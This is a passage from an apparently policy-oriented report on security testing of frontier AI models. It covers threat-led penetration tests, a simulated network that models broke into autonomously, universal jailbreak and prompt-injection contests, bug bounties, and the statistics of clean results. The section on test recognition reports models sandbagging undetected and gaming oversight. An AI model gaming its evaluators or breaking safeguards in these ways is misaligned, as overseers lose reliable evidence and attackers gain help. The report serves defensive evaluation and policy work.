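Banks in the EU already face compulsory exercises of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires threat-led penetration testing, in which testers study who would plausibly attack an institution and then imitate them. Authorities identify the institutions that must take part, and each must run a test at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests at significant institutions, broadly the large banks it supervises directly, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. The ECB has adopted TIBER-EU, a framework that predates DORA, to run these tests. The framework sets out how authorities, institutions, intelligence providers and testers should work together, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

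The bank hires the testers, but DORA requires them to have proven expertise, a good reputation and insurance. Significant banks must use outside testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must use outside testers for every third test. The authority also approves the scope of each test, which makes it harder for a bank to leave out its weakest system.

The testers attack the live systems that run the bank's critical services, as A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER EU* (2024) explains. According to the guide *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks and the testers then have four weeks to report. The defenders' own report and the mandatory purple teaming have a ten-week window. The bank sends the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan, and the authority issues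 an attestation that the test met the rules. The public normally sees none of this. DeepStrike, a company that sells security tests, points out that the attestation does not prove that a bank has no vulnerabilities or will withstand future attacks.

DORA is too new for a full record of results, since the first three-year round runs until 2028. Britain's older scheme, CBEST, began in 2014, and the Bank of England has published summaries of what testers found. These include familiar problems such as weak passwords, unpatched software, staff with more access than they need, and monitoring that misses intruders. The tests therefore find real weaknesses, even at well-funded and closely supervised banks. The summaries cannot show how many thefts the tests prevented, because there is no comparable group of untested banks.

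AI developers could adopt much of this system. The Code does not require an authority to approve the scope of a test, and adding that requirement would stop a company from choosing an easy one. This would be feasible for the few companies the drafters had in mind, although the AI Office would need more security specialists. Compulsory purple teaming would also help, because it makes defenders study the attack before they dismiss it as a fluke.

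But DORA is mainly about whether a bank can keep its services running and recover from an attack. A bank can restore a payment system and may get stolen money back, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. A developer's exercises therefore need to concentrate on whether the defenders stop a thief before the weights get out. A test every three years is also far too infrequent for companies whose own products are changing what attackers can do.

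### The $168 break-in

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The models succeeded in every completed run without human help, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weakness deliberately left for models to find. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped the institute build the network, and experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

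GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing. For its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to the AI Security Institute, no model had completed an earlier, weakly defended network from start to finish until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

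The Code's benchmark attacker has up to €1 million and several months. A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, but those runs are not directly comparable to the benchmark attacker's attempt because the test conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began with a foothold that the benchmark attacker would first have to gain. No security team was watching, so the test cannot show whether defenders would have caught them. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems.

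The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer would have to get past. The $168 does not include the wages of anyone who would plan a real attack. But the models had no internet access and no real employees to deceive, and the institute regards the result as "a floor".

Even with these reservations, the result undermines the idea that a serious break-in takes a large team. The Code's definition compares the whole operation with the work of ten professionals but does not require ten people to take part, so one person with a capable model could qualify. The Security Goal must also reflect what a company's own models can do, so OpenAI could hardly plan its defences as if attackers had no such model.

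The setup error makes the test more relevant to insider threats. An AI agent working inside a developer's network already has a foothold, and the developer has versions of its models with few safeguards. Zero Energy may be a better guide to that situation than a test that starts outside the network.

The result also shows that a security review can miss weaknesses. Experts had examined Zero Energy's design, which followed many standard defensive practices, yet the models found ways to break in that nobody had planted. The Code lets a company substitute other measures, but the company should be reluctant to replace a red team with another review.

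Strong defences can still help. Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. This suggests that some targets remain beyond these models, although a developer cannot assume that its own network is one of them.

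### How often and how hard to test

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in a year, and about 200-fold in the three years that a bank may leave between tests. The 200-fold figure is not a forecast, but even a yearly exercise could be out of date months before the next one.

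Developers would do better to tie full exercises to the arrival of more capable models. They should run one before staff start using such a model widely inside the company, because the danger from insiders begins then rather than at release. A sensible minimum is one exercise every six months, because the Code generally requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least that often. A fresh exercise would give them current evidence that their defences still meet the Security Goal.

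Between full exercises, developers can use AI to attack their own systems. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. It found and fixed several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. If an attack costs a few hundred dollars, a company can afford to repeat it after every major change to its network. It will still need people to test the security of its buildings and whether callers can trick its help desk.

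The full exercises should also be harder than the benchmark implies. Testers should have the strongest available models, without safeguards, and enough money to run them many times. Some attacks should start outside the company and others from a foothold inside, as the institute plans for the next version of Zero Energy. The security team should work its normal rota, because at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed an attack that starts at six on a Friday evening would finish before half past nine the next morning.

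Criminals may not have to wait long for similar tools. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed frontier models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute has since measured a narrower gap. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would appear around the middle of 2027. However, the institute warned that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in frontier models' skills.

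Weaker AI tools are already helping attackers. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). A developer therefore shouldn't spend its whole testing budget on unusual attacks and neglect old passwords. It also needs to fix weaknesses quickly. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

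### What developers have disclosed

Leading developers have said more about having such tests than about their results. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, provides for audits of the security programme, with findings reported to management. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the methods recommended for these audits, including outside checks of the company's risk assessment and periodic, broad testing by independent expert red-teamers. These methods are close to what Appendix 4.5 calls for. But the ASL-3 standard is not designed to stop states that specifically target the company, so it falls short of RAND's level 4.

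OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, a firm that later helped build Zero Energy, was simulating attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. In 2026, when it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model would reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability, OpenAI said it had "scaled up robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls". Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends RAND security levels for models that reach particular danger thresholds. These levels indicate which attackers the company hopes to stop, but they don't show whether a red team has managed to break in.

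Companies have a good reason to keep the details secret, since a full report on a successful break-in would help other thieves. But the AI Security Institute published the number of runs, the time and money they took, and the conditions that made them easier, without describing how the models got in. Once a developer has closed the routes found in its own exercises, it could similarly publish the size of the red team, its starting position, whether it reached the decoy weights, and how long the defenders took to notice.

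## What can red-teaming a model establish?

One successful attack proves that a model's safeguards can fail. Failed attacks prove much less, because the next tester may have more time, better access or a new idea. The most informative red-teaming results therefore include how long the testers took to succeed, or how long they tried before giving up.

Testers also have to find out what an attacker would gain by bypassing a model's safeguards. It hardly matters that a persistent user can get past the refusals if the model can't help anyone make a weapon, but the safeguards may be the main obstacle if it could help a great deal. The Code of Practice covers tests of both the model's abilities and its safeguards.

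### What the Code expects of testers

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art. Its examples include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task when the model helps them, and red-teaming. A signatory would struggle to skip red-teaming, even though Measure 3.2 allows other methods, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing and the Measure also calls for some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

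Appendix 3.3, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, narrows the choice further by requiring companies to assess their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The more a company's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. A company that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous can concentrate on measuring what the model can do, but if it admits the model could help a terrorist and relies on the model refusing, it has to put most of its effort into trying to get past those refusals.

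Poor testing can make a model look weaker than it is. Appendix 3.2 addresses this through elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the threat scenario, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They might let it work for longer, connect it to other software or train it further on the task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records some methods developers have reported using, including flexible limits on how much text a model may use in cyber tests.

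Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, a testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question, which its members might show with a doctorate, three years of relevant work or a published evaluation method. The company must give the team enough computing power to repeat long runs, engineers to fix bugs that lower the scores, and information such as past results. Where appropriate, testers also get the model version with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought and a view of its internal calculations. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods, which can still be short for a team that has to design a new test first.

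Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The model must also score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A model with weaker safeguards could still qualify, because the company may not know they are weaker until somebody attacks them.

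The second exception applies if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so a small developer might need the exception. A company with Google's money and reputation would find it harder to explain why it could not appoint anyone qualified.

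### One exercise, from threat scenario to retest

OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it tested the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. The exercise began with a threat scenario, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they lack. For cyberattacks, OpenAI chose three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It reasoned that each would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required would rise rapidly if the attacker needed a new jailbreak for every exchange. OpenAI told its testers to concentrate on finding a universal jailbreak, which would remove that obstacle because it works across many requests.

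The developer next has to define a successful attack, preferably before testing starts. OpenAI first required an attack to produce forbidden answers to several example requests, and testers graded those answers against written criteria. A strict definition can give a model a clean record despite a worrying partial success.

The testers then need access. Four private firms had access for more than a month, starting on 3 June. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the monitor model that decides whether to block an answer, and could see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. The AI Security Institute had similar access and could also see the exact wording of the policies. In earlier tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI had also given the institute a model with certain guardrails removed, and had switched off some protections so that the institute's testers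 could attack others separately. With such access, testers can put the safeguards under more pressure than ordinary attackers can, which helps make up for testers having only weeks when the public has no time limit.

The attack can combine people and machines. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single standard AI chip.

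When an attack works, the testers rate its severity. For the later GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes rating an attack by how much forbidden help it unlocks and how much it reduces the model's competence. A jailbreak that leaves the model confused is less useful to a criminal. The best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 left the model's competence almost intact. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards working, the attacker completed 10.0%.

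OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and repeated the attack, and the success rate fell to zero. This shows the repair worked against that one attack. To learn whether it works more widely, testers also have to try variations and older attacks, as OpenAI did for Astra. None of the variations produced a working exploit on its benchmark, but searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks, and OpenAI had to add further protections.

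The retest also needs to cover the version that customers will get. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final fix. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept changing the safeguards while the private firms attacked them, so the final version got less than the full month of testing. Developers could avoid this by freezing the safeguards for the last week or two so that testers can attack the finished product.

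### What testers found in 2025 and 2026

The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But finding one now takes more effort. For one leading model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that extracted answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

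Those two models show what a determined developer can achieve against one kind of misuse, but other safeguards have improved much less. The speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse. The AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to find, and that the model answered some requests without one.

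More capable models are not reliably safer either. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes improvements in resistance mainly to the money and work companies put into safeguards. This makes the Code's exception for "similarly safe" models riskier than it looks, since two models with matching benchmark scores may still differ widely in how well they resist attack.

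Testers could still break cyber safeguards in mid-2026. OpenAI reported that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of cyber testing up to release, often within hours, and that these did not appear to weaken the model's hacking skills. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got a more favorable result for the same model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. After several hundred thousand prompts, the toolkit had found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost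 less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to break the safeguards in every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI's toolkit automatically recombined known techniques, whereas the institute's experts could study the safeguards from the inside and invent new ones. OpenAI had also worked on the jailbreaks that the institute reported. Either result alone would have misled a regulator, because together they suggest that GPT-5.6 could resist an attacker with a modest budget and standard tools, but not a skilled team with privileged access.

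Large public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times (roughly 3.4% of attempts), and all 22 models failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Some of the attacks also worked on models outside the competition, so an attack found on one developer's model can work on a rival's.

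*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest that tested 13 models against instructions planted in material that an agent reads while working. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants produced 271,588 chats and 8,648 successful attacks, a success rate of 3.2% per chat. But participants could practise before submitting an attack, and the success rate per submission was 12.8%, based on 67,634 submissions. A developer could truthfully quote either figure, so a red-team report needs to state what counts as an attempt. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fair, so customers may be using versions that behave differently.

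The two contests do not show whether agents became safer between 2025 and 2026, because the models, targets and rules all changed. The company Gray Swan assembled a fixed set of attacks from its 2026 contests, which allows a closer comparison. According to OpenAI, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the contests took place before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted the attacks to its weaknesses.

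Organizers can also recruit a large and varied group of testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise in late 2024, open to all US residents, in which 457 people enrolled and looked for ways to make three language models break their rules. A later challenge in Singapore looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries. Large groups like these may notice harms that a small expert team would miss, particularly in languages the experts do not speak. They are less suited to testing for biological weapons risks, because judging an answer takes specialist knowledge and publishing a successful attack could be dangerous.

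### How much a clean result proves

If testers make *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all of them do fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

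If all 300 attempts fail, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. Even a rate that low can matter, because an attacker who can keep trying needs just one success. The table shows which success rates can't be ruled out after runs of different lengths with no successes.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts at that rate |
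|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | more than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A thousand attempts is not many, given that participants in the 2026 contest averaged 585 chats each and software can make attempts far faster than people.

Even these bounds are too optimistic if attackers adapt. A tester learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise over time. The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak took an expert seven hours. If the expert had stopped after six, the formula would have produced a reassuring bound from hundreds of failed attempts, even though a jailbreak was only about an hour away.

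The attempts may also resemble one another. Three hundred small variations on one idea test little more than that idea, and if it fails, most of them will too. The organisers of the 2026 contest removed exact copies of attacks, but their method could not catch a copy with a changed word. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, other people can use it with a high chance of success on the first attempt.

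Attempts in the 2025 competition succeeded 3.4% of the time on average. If each attempt had that chance independently, ten attempts would include at least one success about 30% of the time. Yet *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that with ten queries the success rate approached 100% for most models, presumably because someone who already knows which attacks work does not choose attacks at random.

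Counting teams can make more sense than counting attempts. Four private firms attacked GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. If each firm counts as one independent trial, the exact calculation (3/*n* is too rough for so few) shows only that fewer than about 53% of similar teams would succeed. The four firms are also not a fair sample of possible attackers, which the calculation assumes. The firms had better access than a criminal would, and most criminals are less skilled, but a hostile state could assemble a larger team and keep it working for a year.

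Developers can report results in a way that accounts for persistent attackers. In some of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gave the attacker a set number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it resisted all of them. It then showed how the model's success rate changed as the number of attempts grew. This is much more useful than an average over single attempts, although the result still depends on how good the attacker is.

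Results on fixed sets of old jailbreaks are easier to misread. On one set of requests for high-risk biological help, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. But OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, was bound to do badly. Half the attacks came from a source that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes Astra's score more credible. The gap is still weak evidence of how the two models would compare against a new attacker.

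Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to consider that tests may have underestimated the model or that someone may get around the safeguards. It does not specify the margin's size. A company that has run 300 attack attempts without a success could reasonably start by assuming a success rate of 1% rather than zero, and then raise it to allow for attackers who learn.

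### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI simulated internal use of its models on coding tasks taken from real work. In 8.83% of the runs, Astra's chain of thought showed that it suspected an evaluation, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.75%. Although the tasks were real, something about the simulation evidently revealed that it was a test.

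These figures include only the suspicions that a model writes down. This limitation is growing, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told the models to reason in a particular way, or to avoid thinking about the question in their written reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of medium length and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it could also do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

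There is less evidence that models do this on their own initiative. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model that wrote that it intended to underperform, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. That search covered older models. In September 2026 OpenAI published examples of what it calls oversight gaming, in which Astra reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it and then acted on that reasoning in ways that would undermine the test.

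A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some results more than others. If testers get a model to give dangerous instructions, those instructions are dangerous whether or not the model suspected a test. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge is more doubtful, and so is a spotless record in a test of whether the model obeys restrictions. Filters that work separately from the model should be less affected, since their task is to classify text, whether or not it comes from a tester.

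The Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception, such as sandbagging, during evaluations. One method is to repeat the analysis without the tasks in which a model showed signs of suspecting a test. OpenAI did this when it compared the smaller GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol had 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour overall, and about 37% fewer after OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the models it was comparing had mentioned a test. Those tasks therefore don't explain the improvement, but it might still be due to models suspecting a test without mentioning it.

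Testers can also use probes to look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. The AI Security Institute found that these probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only the model's text became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both methods became less accurate. No available method can rule out that a model has recognised a test and is hiding this, so a clean result deserves less weight as models get better at controlling what they reveal.

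### Is it only for show?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues surveyed industry exercises and the research literature. They found that exercises differed in their purpose, what was attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the developer did with the results. They argued that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to security theatre, meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them. The criticism was fair at the time, because a company could announce that dozens of experts had tested its model without explaining what they had tried or whether anything had changed as a result.

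Better reporting partly addresses this. Under the Code, a signatory must tell the AI Office how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities and how the results compare with those of people, where that comparison makes sense. OpenAI's recent accounts show that a company can publish much of this without helping attackers, but also that a summary can mislead. The finding that four firms discovered no qualifying jailbreak of Astra would be more informative with the number of hours they spent. It also does not cover harmful requests that the model answers without any jailbreak. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, an improvement on 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in six, although the answers to such requests can vary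 in how dangerous they are.

Independent testers are another safeguard against red-teaming done for show. The Code requires evaluators, like security reviewers, to be independent of the company they assess, and it also protects them from retaliation over their testing and publications after release. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would seem too dependent, but the Code doesn't say how much income is too much. OpenAI values its long relationships with private red teams because they don't have to learn its systems again for each model. That is a real benefit, but a long relationship also gives a firm a reason to stay on good terms with its client. A government institute has less to lose by reporting bad news, and OpenAI's own document included the AI Security Institute's prediction that it would find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

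Independent testers cannot make a developer act on what they find. Pass criteria set in advance are meant to do that. CSET notes that the Code requires companies to define their risk tiers beforehand, so that they cannot relax their standards just before a release. However, the tiers mainly concern what a model can do, and the Code does not specify how long the model's safeguards must withstand an attack. A company could fill this gap by promising, for instance, not to release a model until experts with inside access had spent 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

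GPT-5.6 would have failed such a test for cyber misuse. OpenAI judged that releasing it was still justified because broad access to the model's cyber skills would help defenders more than attackers, and because it had further protections, including monitoring and account bans, to catch people who got past the first ones. Those are legitimate reasons, but a company should state them before it sees the results, along with what would change its mind. Otherwise it can take a clean test as proof of safety and still claim that a failed one shows the testing works.

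A shared standard would also prevent each company from choosing an easy test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that every frontier model should withstand using only defences that some developer already runs. FAR.AI presents the standard as a minimum and does not claim that a model that passes is safe. Companies may train their models to pass any published test, so FAR.AI kept some attacks secret. Regulators would probably have to do the same, and regularly replace the secret attacks as new jailbreaks appear.

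## Do bug bounties find the flaws that matter?

The Code of Practice is firmer about bounties for software than for a model's behaviour. The bounties in Appendix 4.5 are meant to check network software. Jailbreaks fall outside that purpose because a jailbreak can succeed while the software works as its engineers intended.

Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, mentions bounties only as an example. A signatory could therefore pay for reports of flaws in its website, refuse to pay for jailbreaks and still follow both provisions, provided it monitors for dangerous behaviour in some other way. As reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the measure also requires the company to give enough independent external evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". Most bounty hunters never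 get such good access, but the company chooses this smaller group of evaluators, and the Code does not entitle them to a reward.

HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company, which sells bounty programmes, recommended these provisions to the drafters. The provisions still leave each developer to decide which flaws are worth paying for.

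### What the companies pay for

OpenAI's security bounty, which began in April 2023, covers software flaws in products such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The company raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it also raised the ordinary rewards, more than quadrupling, on average, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

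For years OpenAI did not pay researchers for reporting jailbreaks. In the 2024 terms of its security bounty, it explained that problems with a model's behaviour are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it sent researchers who found them to an unpaid form. Piao and colleagues took the title of their study from a similar argument, that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". There is some truth in this, because engineers can often close a hole in a website quickly, while a jailbreak may work again in different words after they have blocked the first version. But companies most need to hear early about the flaws that are slow to fix.

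In March 2026 OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that mainly covers agents (OpenAI, 2026). A researcher can earn a reward by showing, for example, that text planted by a stranger takes over a user's browser agent and makes it leak private information. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The maximum for a software flaw is now about 23 times that amount.

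OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in a private programme limited to biology. In July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into an ongoing one that covers its later frontier models, and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win it, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge. Researchers apply by describing their experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

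Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has similar terms. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, depending on how detailed and accurate those answers are. Participants get free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest and most advanced one. They may say publicly that they take part, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

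Anthropic's bug bounty has narrowed in scope as its prizes have grown. In 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas including weapons and cybersecurity. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025), and the current programme covers only biology. Neither Anthropic's standing programme nor OpenAI's now advertises a prize for a universal jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. The gap is conspicuous because the AI Security Institute kept finding such jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 until its release. Both companies also run occasional targeted campaigns, which could fill the gap, and OpenAI pays private firms to look for these jailbreaks.

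Google's AI bounty pays at most $20,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google prioritizes attacks that make its AI take harmful actions or leak sensitive data, and it excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. The bounty does cover theft of a model's complete weights, but a reward of $20,000 or less looks small when the attacker in the Code's security benchmark has up to €1 million to spend on such a theft.

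There is less information about the other developers. Quinn reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to AI and to outside open-source code that affects its cloud services. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025. It found that Meta paid only for privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract training data, and it listed no programme at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Those entries may be out of date, since OpenAI had no safety bounty then either.

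| Programme | What it pays for | Jailbreaks | Entry | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Software flaws | No | Open | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | No | Open | $7,500 at launch |
| OpenAI biology | Defeating a biosafety challenge | Universal only | Application and non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
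| Anthropic model safety | Detailed answers to harmful biological questions | Universal only | Application and non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, theft of weights and other security flaws | No | Open | $20,000 |

The lack of a jailbreak bounty is not always a developer's most urgent problem. FAR.AI was able to break Grok 4.5's safeguards for $58, so with a $35,000 prize, xAI would be paying outsiders to run attacks that it could run itself for far less. A large prize becomes worthwhile once these cheap attacks fail.

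### What bounties have found

Security bounties produce a steady supply of valid reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, OpenAI had rewarded 409 by March 2026, or about a dozen a month. Quinn put the average payout over the previous three months at about $591. An exceptional flaw can earn up to $100,000, so that average suggests most of the findings were minor.

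The figures from an older programme are similar. The British security company Sophos has run a public bounty since December 2017 and has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it received, or 19%. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the mythos era* puts the total cost at $599,695, or about $447 per valid flaw, which is cheap for more than eight years of outside scrutiny. But neither company's totals show how many of the flaws could have given an intruder access to something valuable. For an AI developer, a regulator would learn more from the number of critical flaws and how close each one could have brought an intruder to the model weights.

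The evidence about jailbreaks is better because Anthropic has published the results of its early programmes, which tested filters it calls constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 800 people applied to the first test and Anthropic invited 405, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers*, a jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. The estimate is based on hours that participants reported in surveys, and its 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417.

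In February 2025 Anthropic held a public jailbreak challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed every level and earned a total of $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

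Participants in the open challenge thus found something that the vetted group had missed. They may have had an easier target, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards in between, but the result still shows what a bounty can add to a developer's own measurements. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That average doesn't show that a team with a universal jailbreak could get through repeatedly. Anthropic learned this because it had offered money for such a jailbreak.

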